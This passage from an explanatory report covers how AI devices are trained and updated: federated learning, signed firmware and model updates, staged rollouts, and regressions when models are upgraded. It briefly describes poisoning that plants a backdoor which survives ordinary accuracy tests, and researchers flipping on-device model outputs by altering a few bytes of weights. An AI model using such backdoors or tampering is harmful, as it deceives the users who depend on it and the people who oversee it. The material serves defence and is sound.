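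One defence is clipping, where the server limits how far each device can move the model in one round. With a limit of 0.10, A's change of −7.9 becomes −0.10. Another is to replace the average with a statistic less affected by extreme values, such as the median, the middle value of the three.

| Server's method | All devices honest | A sends −7.4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.60 | −1.00 | No protection |
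| Clipping at 0.10, then weighted average | 0.57 | 0.53 | Reduces B's honest change by half |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.54 | Ignores how much data each device has |

Both defences stop A from pulling the weight down to −1, but they also suppress unusual honest data. Suppose the devices are cars and B is the only one that drives on icy roads. Its weight changed the most because it drove in different conditions, and clipping discards half of what it learned. In a large fleet, a median could completely ignore the few cars that had driven on ice. Sen and Dasgupta note that a server without access to the devices' data will always find it hard to distinguish unusual data from manipulation.

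Clipping also allows small shifts, which an attacker can repeat every round. Sen and Dasgupta describe a narrower attack, in which poisoning plants a backdoor that makes the model give a wrong answer only when it receives a particular input. Such a model could still pass ordinary accuracy tests.

Central training is also vulnerable, because a device can upload a forged recording. But the maker can inspect that recording, compare it with others and remove it before retraining.

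### What weight changes reveal

Weight changes can expose the data that a device was supposed to keep private. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of language models that have a separate weight for each word. Training changes only the weights for words that occur in the text, so if the weight for "biopsy" changes, whoever runs the server can tell that the phone's owner typed that word. Larger networks mix information from many examples, which makes it harder to recover, but Sen and Dasgupta cite attacks that reconstructed training images and text from the updates.

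Secure aggregation hides each device's contribution by adding secret numbers that cancel out in the total. In the honest example, the three devices contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.27 to the average. Suppose A and B agree on the secret number 3, which A adds and B subtracts. B and C agree on 5, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 3.12, 2.21 and −4.73. None of these reveals a device's real contribution, but they still add up to 0.60.

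This protection also hides the attack. If A sends −7.4, its contribution is −1.48, which becomes 1.52 after A adds 3. Nothing about that value looks unusual, and the server's result is still −1.00. The server also can't clip the individual changes or find their median, because it never receives them separately. A maker can instead add random noise to the updates to obscure any one person's data, but noise may make the model less accurate.

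### Faults that go unnoticed

A maker that collects less data also finds fewer faults. Suppose a fault causes ten crashes a month across a fleet of cars. If the cars report 90% of crashes automatically, the maker hears of nine and can look for a pattern. If it depends on owners to call and only 10% do, it hears of one, which could easily look like an isolated accident.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers with limited telemetry may learn of a crash late or never. A company with better telemetry may therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are no safer.

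According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its driver assistance system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, a month after it happened, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted the company. The NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) lists "inadequate manufacturer awareness of crash events" among the safety issues. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the NTSB found that the system did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment.

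Ford would not have learned of these crashes through federated learning either, because an average of weight changes does not show that a particular car has crashed. A short message with the time, the airbag's status and whether BlueCruise was on would have been enough for Ford to find out and start an investigation, without video of the driver or a record of every journey.

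## How does an update reach a device without being forged or breaking it?

Once a maker has prepared a fix, it still has to get it onto every device in the fleet. Someone else could send the devices a fake update, or the maker could send a genuine one that stops them from working. Digital signatures protect against fakes. To guard against its own mistakes, the maker can keep a spare copy of the old software on each device and release the new version gradually.

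### From the build server to the robot

Suppose the maker of the household robot that put a painted glass in the dishwasher follows good practice. The new vision weights start as a file on the maker's build server, the computer that assembles finished software. The server calculates the file's hash, a fingerprint of typically 32 bytes that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The maker signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. The robot left the factory with the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't make one.

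A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how this works. Suppose the hash is 4, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign, the maker raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4^7 = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16

To check the signature, the robot raises it to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

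16^3 = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the hash, 4

If a forger changes the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the secret number, 7. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work it out. Real RSA keys commonly use a number with more than 600 digits in place of 33, and nobody has published a practical way to split one.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe. If an intruder has slipped malicious code into the build server, the maker will sign that code along with the rest of the update.

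Before downloading the weights, the robot fetches a manifest, a small signed file that describes the update. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, sets out how small devices should receive updates. The manifest helps a device decide whether to trust the author, whether the update is meant for its type of device, whether it is older than the installed version, and where to get and store the file. It also contains the file's hash, so the manifest's signature protects the file too. The maker can therefore put the file on rented servers that it doesn't control. An intruder on one of those servers could delete the file, but the robot would reject a substitute.

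The robot downloads the weights, calculates their hash and compares it with the expected hash. It then writes the new version to a spare partition, a separate area of storage, while the old version keeps running from another. Engineers call this an A/B scheme. It needs room for both versions, but if the power fails during installation, only the spare copy is affected.

*Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) lists the checks a self-driving car should run before it switches to an update. The car checks that it has enough power and storage, that the new parts can exchange data with the rest of the software, and that a new model reaches a minimum accuracy. It should also be parked. A household robot should be on its charger with nothing in its hands.

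The robot then does a test boot. The bootloader, a small program that runs first whenever the robot starts, checks the new software and starts it. A watchdog timer restarts the robot if the new software doesn't signal within a set time that it is working. After a few failed starts, the bootloader goes back to the old partition. If a start succeeds, the robot makes the switch permanent and reports its new version number to the maker.

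Moran notes that a bootloader can recover from firmware that doesn't work only by starting another valid version already on the device or by obtaining a new one. Makers generally don't update the bootloader itself, because if that update failed, nothing would be left to carry out the recovery.

A test boot catches software that doesn't start or that fails a quick check. It wouldn't have caught the change that sent the painted glass to the dishwasher, because the new vision model worked. To prevent such mismatches, Bhattacharjee and Shi also recommend tying code, maps, calibrations and models to a single release and installing all of them or none. The robot's object library and vision weights would then have arrived together. But this covers only what the device installs, so it would have left out the planning model, which was in the cloud.

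### Why one signing key is not enough

A maker with a single private key has to decide where to keep it. If the key is on the update server, the server can sign releases automatically, but anyone who breaks in can sign whatever they like. A key kept in a safe is harder to steal, but an employee has to fetch it for every signature.

An attacker without a key can also do harm by misusing files that the maker signed. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old version with a known security hole. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the device's current version as the latest, so the device never receives a fix. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker sends genuine files from different releases that don't work together.

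The Update Framework, or TUF, is a freely available design that deals with both problems. Work on it began in late 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. TUF divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its keys sign | What this prevents | Where to keep the keys |
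|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for the other roles, and how many of them must sign | Continued use of a stolen key | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of every file | Forged files and endless downloads | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets lists | Mix-and-match attacks | Offline if possible |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot list, with a short expiry time | Unnoticed freeze attacks | Online |

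A device checks for updates by first fetching the timestamp file. If the file points to the same snapshot as before, there is nothing new and the device can stop. Otherwise, it fetches the snapshot list, then the targets list, and finally the update. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the server re-signs the timestamp file at regular intervals. If the file expires after one day, an attacker who intercepts the device's connection can replay Monday's file until Tuesday, but after that the device can tell that something is wrong. It still can't get the update while the attacker blocks the connection, but it can warn its owner.

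The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online, so TUF gives it very little power. A thief could use it to hide a fix for longer, but couldn't get a new file onto the robot without also having the targets keys.

For the most powerful keys, TUF can require signatures from several people. RSTUF's *Signing Keys*, part of the manual for a program that runs TUF repositories, gives the example of an organisation in which five people each hold a root key and any two of them must sign. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves get at least two is

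1 − 0.99^5 − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 ≈ 0.001

or about a tenth of the risk with a single key. The organisation could also lose three of the five keys and carry on. But if all five people keep their keys in the same office, one burglary is enough. TUF's specification warns that if attackers do obtain enough root keys, it is safest to assume that they have taken over the affected machines, and that recovering safely is then nearly impossible.

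### Two repositories for cars

A car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run parts such as the brakes, locks and cameras. Two cars of the same model may have different parts and need different combinations of software, so a server has to draw up a separate software list for each car and sign it with a key kept online. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced carmakers to choose between customising updates on demand and staying secure when someone steals a key.

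Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF to vehicles, avoids the choice by using two repositories. People run the Image repository, which holds all approved software and its hashes, and they can keep its signing keys offline. The Director repository, an automated service with online keys, decides which of these files each car should install.

To get an update, the car sends the Director a list of the software on its ECUs, and each ECU signs its own entry. The Director compares the entries with its database, works out a set of mutually compatible files, and signs instructions for that car. The car's main ECU, called the Primary, then looks up every file in both repositories. It installs a file only if the name, size and hashes match.

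A thief therefore needs both the Director's keys and the Image repository's keys to install an arbitrary program on the car. With the Director's keys alone, the thief can only make the car install files that the Image repository also lists. Stealing just the Image repository's keys would let the thief add a malicious file, but the Director wouldn't send any car an instruction to install it.

An attacker who controls the Director could still cause trouble by choosing genuine files that don't work together, such as a new planning program with an old brake controller. Uptane also allows less powerful ECUs to check only the Director's signature and rely on the Primary for the other checks. If an attacker controlled both the Director and the Primary, such an ECU would accept a forged file. The standard doesn't cover malware in a package the maker approved, or break-ins at the build server.

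### A short program for small devices

The chip that controls one finger of a robot's hand may have too little memory to process several signed lists. The IETF's SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) working group designed a compact manifest for such chips. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues observe in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (2026) that nearly every update consists of a few operations: copying data, transforming it, comparing a hash or a setting with an expected value, and running code. A SUIT manifest is therefore a short program made of commands for these operations.

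For the finger controller, the manifest might instruct the chip to check that its own manufacturer and model are the right ones, fetch the file, compare the file's hash and copy the file into place. The chip has to verify the signature before it reads these instructions. Otherwise an attacker could send a malformed manifest that exploits a bug in the program that reads it.

If the power fails during an update, the chip must be able to continue or start again safely. For example, the chip can keep a journal of completed steps, or the update's author can write commands that are safe to repeat. An update must end either in an error or in a state that the chip can check against known hashes.

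SUIT also separates writing an update from deciding to install it. In Moran's architecture, the firmware's author can't send it straight to the devices and must give it to their operator, who decides when to deploy it. A hospital could use this to test new infusion pump software on one ward before installing it on the others.

The IESG, which approves IETF standards, has approved version 33 of the manifest format as a Proposed Standard. The June 2026 draft is version 37.

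### Going back without reopening old holes

The old version on the spare partition lets the owner undo a bad update, but an attacker could also restore it to bring back a security hole, which is called a rollback attack. Suppose version 6 of the robot's software has a hole that lets a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network steer its arms. Version 7 closes the hole but makes the robot drop plates. Version 6 has a valid signature whether the owner restores it to stop the robot dropping plates or the stranger restores it to steer the arms again.

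Devices usually block old versions with a counter that can only go up. Under SUIT, a device must reject any manifest with a lower sequence number than its current one. But SUIT also lets a device fall back to the next most recent valid manifest if the latest one fails, for instance because the software crashes or the watchdog timer runs out. An attacker with access to the robot might cut the power during every start until the bootloader falls back from version 7 to an older version.

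Moran and colleagues leave the exact policy to whoever builds the device. They note that a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that handles secrets such as encryption keys, may have to stay off rather than return to an older version. A household robot could do the same, since missed chores do little harm. But a patient may be safer with a heart monitor running an old version with a security hole than with no working monitor.

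A maker can ease the conflict by raising the counter only after the new version has worked for a few days, or by raising it only for security fixes. Uptane allows the second approach because a new release's counter can be the same as the old one's, though not lower. If version 7 had changed only the robot's grip, it could have kept version 6's counter, and the owner could have gone back to version 6 freely.

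If version 7 contains a security fix, the maker's best option is to release a version 8 that combines the fix with the old grip. Building and testing it takes time, and the robot drops plates in the meantime. Giving the grip model its own counter would let the owner restore the old grip at once, but could create another untested combination of versions.

Attackers can also use the version counter to block updates. In a fast-forward attack, described in The Update Framework's *Security*, the attacker sets the version number extremely high, so the device rejects every genuine update as an old version.

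### When the update is a model

A signature works the same way for model weights as for a program, because both are bytes. But weights often reach a device by a separate route, as Chrome's model does, so a bootloader that checks the operating system at every start may never check them.

A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. A vision model that learned from images with the colours in the order red, green, blue will make mistakes if the software supplies them as blue, green, red, even if its weights and signature are intact. Bhattacharjee and Shi therefore recommend signing the weights as one package with the calibrations and the programs that prepare the model's input and process its output. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) propose that the manifest also specify the program that runs the model, the settings of the AI chip and the permitted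 versions.

Signing a model means hashing each of its files, listing the hashes and signing the list. The device can check the list when it downloads the model, when it loads it, or both. A check on download finds damage or forgery along the way, but not later changes on the device. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in Apple's products in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*. They collected 1,137 files in Core ML, Apple's format for on-device models, from system software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV.

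They then altered two of the models on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. One helps the phone decide whether to group a person's past interactions or show the most recent. Changing 16 bytes of its weights, enough to store four numbers, reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. The other predicts whether a person will use a widget, and changing 64 bytes reversed every answer. In the code they inspected, the researchers found no checksum or signature check on the weights when the system loaded a model.

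The team needed a jailbroken device, one with Apple's restrictions removed, to make these changes. On an ordinary iPhone, the system's own models sit on a sealed volume, a part of storage that programs can't write to and that the phone verifies when it starts. Even an attacker with full administrator rights couldn't have altered them without breaking the seal, and on the test device a restart restored the original answers. The team didn't try to forge an update from Apple. It found no protection for these files other than the seal, but it didn't show that a stranger could replace the models on a normal phone.

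Eleven of the files, copies of three models, carried a marker that lets the phone retrain them on its owner's data. Agyemang and colleagues found no signature checks for these models either, and legitimate retraining can't be distinguished from tampering by looking at the file. They suggest checking a hash whenever the phone loads a model, and signing models that can change.

Apple's signature can't cover weights that a phone has adjusted itself, since Apple has never seen them. The phone would have to sign the new weights with its own key. Oesch and colleagues advise giving every device separate credentials, none of which can sign for the whole fleet. A thief who extracted the key from one phone could then tamper with that phone's model but not with anyone else's.

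Even perfect signing does not protect against a harmful model that the maker has approved. A model's weights, unlike ordinary program code, contain little that a reviewer can read. Oesch and colleagues suggest regularly giving devices test inputs with known correct answers. This could expose a damaged model, but it could easily miss a backdoor.

### How many devices, and for how long?

An update can have a valid signature and start successfully but still have many undiscovered faults, so makers often use a staged rollout, in which a small share of the fleet gets the update first. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend comparing the updated vehicles with the others and automatically stopping the rollout if, for example, unexpected braking becomes significantly more common.

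The size of the first stage depends on how rare a fault the maker wants to find. Suppose a fault strikes at random, on average once in 10,000 device-days, where a device-day is one device running for one day. The chance of seeing no fault in n device-days is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

To rule out such a fault at 95% confidence, the maker needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

n = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000

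Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 device-days takes about three days on 10,000 devices, if the fault doesn't occur in that time. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, by which ruling out a fault that occurs once in N device-days takes about 3N device-days without one. Sending the update to a small group first also limits the damage, because this fault would occur about once a day on 10,000 devices but about 500 times a day in a fleet of 5 million.

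A rarer fault can easily go undetected. One that occurs once in 100,000 device-days has only a 26% chance of appearing during the test, yet it would occur 50 times a day across the full fleet.

The formula also treats 10,000 devices over three days the same as 100 devices over 300 days. If a program slowly uses up memory and crashes after a week, testing the larger group for three days will not reveal the problem. The devices also have to be typical of the fleet. If a carmaker starts in Phoenix, where it hardly ever snows, even a million fault-free days there are no evidence against a fault that occurs only in snow.

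The calculation holds only if the maker hears about every fault. If the devices report only half of them, the test needs 60,000 device-days. A device that can't start can't report, so the maker has to treat silence as a possible fault. The maker may also take years to learn of a fault that nobody recognises as one, such as a robot that grips slightly too hard.

Most faults also occur occasionally with the old version, so an increase is hard to detect. Suppose the old version stops unexpectedly once in 10,000 device-days and the new one twice as often. In 30,000 device-days, the maker would expect three stops from the old version and six from the new one. If the maker halts the rollout at six stops, it will miss the doubling about 45% of the time, and it will halt an update that is no worse than the old version about 8% of the time. Reducing both errors to 5% or less takes about 170,000 device-days,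 or 17 days on the same 10,000 devices.

Delaying an update is risky when it closes a security hole. Uptane's list of threats includes attackers who compare the old and new versions to find out what the maker has fixed. They can start looking for the hole as soon as the first devices receive the fix, while the rest of the fleet is still exposed.

In July 2024, an update that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent without a staged rollout caused widespread computer crashes. Its Falcon software looks for attacks on business computers and regularly receives small files that describe new ones. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but CrowdStrike sent these files to every machine at once so that it could respond quickly to new threats. On 19 July, one of these files made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data in a list of 20. Falcon read memory that it shouldn't have, which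 crashed Windows.

That August, CrowdStrike reported that its automated checker had passed the file because the checker, too, expected 21 pieces of data. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Many machines crashed again every time they started, so they couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to delete the file by hand.

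The faulty file came from CrowdStrike itself, so checking for forgeries would not have helped. It crashed machines so quickly and reliably that sending it to a few hundred of them and waiting ten minutes would have revealed the problem. Falling back to the previous file after a failed start would have avoided most of the manual repairs.

CrowdStrike had treated the file as data rather than as a new version of its program, and applied weaker controls to it. Makers of AI devices could make the same mistake with maps, instructions and model weights. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for its data files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

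### Signatures that have to last for decades

A car or an industrial robot may stay in use for 20 years, and its signature scheme may not remain secure for that long. Researchers have expected for decades that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other common signature schemes. US standards now include post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand such a computer.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies name no algorithms and withhold their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards are not affected. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break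 RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. It is not public whether they weaken any other scheme that devices use to check updates.

If someone learned to forge signatures under one signature scheme, every device that relied on that scheme alone would accept the forger's updates. A maker therefore has to replace the scheme before anyone breaks it, because the update that introduces the new scheme is signed with the old one. After a break, a device couldn't distinguish that update from a forgery, so someone would have to visit each device or bring it in for service.

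SUIT allows several signatures on one manifest, each made with a different algorithm. During a transition, the maker can sign every update with both the old scheme and a post-quantum one. Older devices check the signature they support, and updated devices check the new one. The updated devices must then stop accepting the old signature by itself, or an attacker who can forge it could still get them to accept a fake update.

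TUF and Uptane also let makers replace keys and signature schemes through the root file. Under Uptane, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign each new root file. A car that has been offline for five years must check every root file it missed, in order, before it can trust the latest.

Small devices may be hard to move to a new signature scheme because the code that checks signatures is in the bootloader, which makers avoid updating. Post-quantum signatures also take up more space. An Ed25519 signature, one of the types that TUF recommends, is 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, is 2,420 bytes. A device sold today without space for a second scheme may have no safe way to add one later.

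## Why can an upgrade that scores better on average fail where the old version worked?

An update can have a valid signature, install without trouble and give more right answers than the old version, yet fail at tasks the old version handled. A staged rollout may not reveal these failures, because the devices keep running and most owners are better off. The average score doesn't reveal them either, because it measures how many mistakes a model makes but not which ones.

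### Counting flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If both versions face the same test cases, then

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ number of cases

Suppose the maker of the household robot tests two versions of its vision model on 10,000 photographs of objects. The old version gets 90% right and the new one 93%.

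| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 700 of the old version's mistakes and makes 400 new ones, so it gets 300 more photographs right, a gain of 3 percentage points. More than half of its mistakes are on objects the old version recognised. An owner who knows the robot confuses candle holders with glasses can keep candle holders off the table, but has no reason to worry about a vase it has recognised every day for a year. The average also counts every photograph equally, so it would rise even if the corrected mistakes involved mugs and the new ones involved knives.

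The two accuracies alone don't determine the number of flips. Accuracies of 90% and 93% are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 700 negative flips. If the new version's mistakes were unrelated to the old one's, 90% of them would fall on photographs that the old version got right, producing 630 negative flips. A result of 400 means that the two versions share some weaknesses.

Researchers report flip rates in two ways. Some divide the number of flips by all cases, which gives 4% here, and others divide it only by the cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. The two rates differ much more when the old version was often wrong.

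### Why retraining moves the mistakes

Training reduces a model's average error. Unless engineers add a further goal, it doesn't favour keeping the answers the previous version got right. Many different sets of weights reach about the same average error, and small details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, determine which set training produces.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training photographs but different starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. If half of those differences are negative flips, where the old network was right and the new one is wrong, replacing one network with the other would break 5.2% of cases without improving average accuracy. Even going from AlexNet, an early network, to the much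 more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of photographs.

Close decisions flip most easily. Suppose the old vision model gives a frosted tumbler a 52% chance of being a glass and a 48% chance of being a candle holder. If retraining moves 3 points from glass to candle holder, the answer changes. The same shift wouldn't change the answer for a plain glass at 95%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that flips are most likely when an update introduces new categories, and that even confident answers can flip if the old model relied on a misleading clue. For example, the old model might have identified a glass confidently and correctly, but partly because of the tablecloth under it.

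Engineers can train a new model to make fewer negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's output, more heavily on examples the old model got right. When they trained the same design twice, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of cases, while the overall error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced negative flips further, to 1.70%, but the combination had about 16 times as many weights, which would be hard to fit on a phone. Only the company that trains the model can use these methods, because an app developer or a hospital receives the finished weights.

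### Flips in language models

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer could be due to chance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions 50 times each. The questions tested specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. Xu and Wu counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if its share of right answers was at least 20 percentage points lower than the older model's and chance was an unlikely explanation.

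Xu and Wu compared each pair of models on each of the three tests. In all nine comparisons, the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. In the six where the average rose, it did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the olympiad problems but did reliably worse on 6% of them. The rate is probably lower for routine requests, because Xu and Wu picked tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

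In the same study, a developer who asked each question only once would have missed more than half of the questions that reliably got worse. There were 202 such questions across the nine comparisons. With a single try, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these belonged to the 202 questions.

Some of the losses were only in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower under marking that allowed small differences in layout. A robot's controller programmed to accept only a bare number could reject the whole reply because of one extra line that a person might not notice.

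The same update can also help one app and harm another. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade how well passages of text answered search queries, and compared their grades with human grades. With a prompt that asked directly for a grade, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a prompt that made the model work through a list of questions first, the same move raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. The company that releases a model can't test every prompt its customers have written, so its published scores may not predict how well the model works in a particular app.

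### Can software tell which cases will flip?

If a device could detect a likely flip as it happened, it could ask a person or send that request to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for such a warning sign in six updates of openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so they are closer in size to a phone's model than to the leading cloud models. The tests were two sets each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

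Upgrades turned many right answers wrong on some tasks and few on others. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points, but Qwen3 missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On school mathematics, it missed only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Qwen2.5 had probably guessed some of the 365 multiple-choice answers, since it got fewer than half of those questions right overall.

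Sheng and Lu tried two groups of signals. The first group uses one version of the model:

- its confidence in its answer
- the gap between its scores for the two best options
- how widely it spreads its attention over the question

The second group compares the two versions:

- how differently they distribute probability over the possible answers
- how likely each version finds the text that one of them wrote
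- how their probabilities for the next word differ at each step
- how far the numbers inside the network have moved

The researchers scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Guessing would score 50%. They then checked whether combining each signal with the new model's confidence predicted flips better than confidence alone.

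On the main multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence alone ranked 82% to 85% of such pairs correctly in the five updates that Sheng and Lu treated as typical. They treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to the far stronger Llama 3, as an extreme case. On harder mathematics and on programming, signals that compared the two versions' probabilities helped most often, but not for every update. Combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one.

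The old model's low confidence predicted flips well on the main multiple-choice test, where it ranked 74% to 84% of pairs correctly. On one of the programming tests, it ranked only 44% to 64% correctly, which is close to guessing, so flips were not simply the questions that were hard for the old model.

These results also assume that someone knows which of the old answers were right, but a device in use doesn't have that information. Without it, the new model's confidence fell from 82–85% to 59–63% on the main multiple-choice test. Low confidence is a poor warning here because it also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old model gains nothing. Comparing the two answers doesn't solve the problem either, because when they differ, the new model may have corrected an old mistake.

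### Sending risky cases to the old model

A device that keeps both models can use the old one for requests that look risky. This undoes negative flips, but also positive ones. If the robot's software sent a random 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs to the old vision model, it would undo about 40 negative flips and about 70 positive ones, so the robot would get about 30 more photographs wrong than with the new model alone. To help, the device's risk signal must pick out more negative flips than positive ones.

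Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending 10% of the requests to the old model each time. In school mathematics, the new model's confidence caught 40% of the negative flips. A signal that compared the two versions caught 27% but lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points, because it undid more repairs than flips. In one programming test, a comparison signal caught 31% of the flips but left accuracy unchanged. Only the third case, another programming test, had a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points (three of the 164 problems). Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

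Even the best of these signals missed 60% of the flips. The device would also have to store two models and, for the comparison signals, run both on every request, which takes more time and battery power. A maker might accept that for a few dangerous tasks. For instance, a robot could refuse to pick up an object if the old and new vision models disagree about whether it is a knife. The robot wouldn't have to decide which model is right, but it would refuse more often and still make any mistake that both models share.

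### Can developers keep the old model?

App developers could avoid failures introduced by an upgrade by staying on the version they have tested. Apple doesn't let them do this with the language model built into its devices, which it replaced with iOS 26.4 and again with iOS 27. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how an app could detect the active version and whether it could pin one. An Apple engineer replied that there was "currently no pinning or model version retrieval API". An app can infer the model from the operating system version, but it can't switch back to the old model.

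Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells developers to record their prompts' outputs before an update, compare them with the new model's, and keep a separate prompt for each version if necessary. Apple supplies the older model only as part of its beta program, so developers who don't record its outputs in time may have nothing to compare. Apple also suggests storing prompts on a server so that developers can quickly restore an earlier wording.

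Developers who used adapters depended even more on a particular model version, because each adapter fits only one version of the base model. Apple estimated that training an adapter took 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. It also told developers to test every adapter with every model version, including for safety. The last training toolkit, version 26.0.0, covers system 26, and Apple lists no separate toolkit for the model that came with 26.4.

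In another forum thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple staff pointed developers to a new framework called Core AI after the company dropped adapters with iOS 27. A developer who had spent months teaching the model a company's terminology couldn't carry that work over to the new system as an adapter, however well it had performed.

Since June 2026, Apple has let apps use other on-device models through the same programming tools. A developer who supplies the weights decides when they change, and so can pin the model to one version. But a whole model takes up far more storage than an adapter, and the developer becomes responsible for fixing its faults. Device owners can keep Apple's old model only by refusing the system update, which means they also miss its security fixes.

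### How long a pinned version lasts

Companies that run cloud models often allow pinning. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that a developer can call a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4o", or a dated one, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The company may move the general name to a newer model at any time, but the dated name refers to a fixed version, so developers should use and record the dated name.

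A fixed model version is available only until the company retires it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. By Kim's estimate, 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days late. Not all of the apps had broken in the meantime, since two reviewers classed 40% of a sample of the late changes as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure.

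Changes came earlier when the notice was longer. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. Part of that difference may be because leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code, which encourages planning. Kim's figures also leave out software that nobody ever repaired, which could matter for devices whose maker has lost interest or gone out of business.

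To move off the retired model, apps that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 added lines of code, while apps built on a specially trained version of it needed a median of 693. Some apps also hid failed requests. In one that identified dog breeds, the error-handling code returned "Golden Retriever" each time a request failed. If a robot's software responded to a missing cloud model by reporting a clear path, the robot would keep moving and its owner would see no error message.

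When a pinned model is retired, the developer must also accept the flips from several updates at once. Pinning therefore gives the developer time to test, but it only postpones the change. Until then, the pinned model keeps its mistakes, including any dangerous ones that a newer version has fixed.

### When the weights stay the same

Pinning the weights also doesn't prevent changes to the rest of the system. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models write and edit software, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights.

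| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
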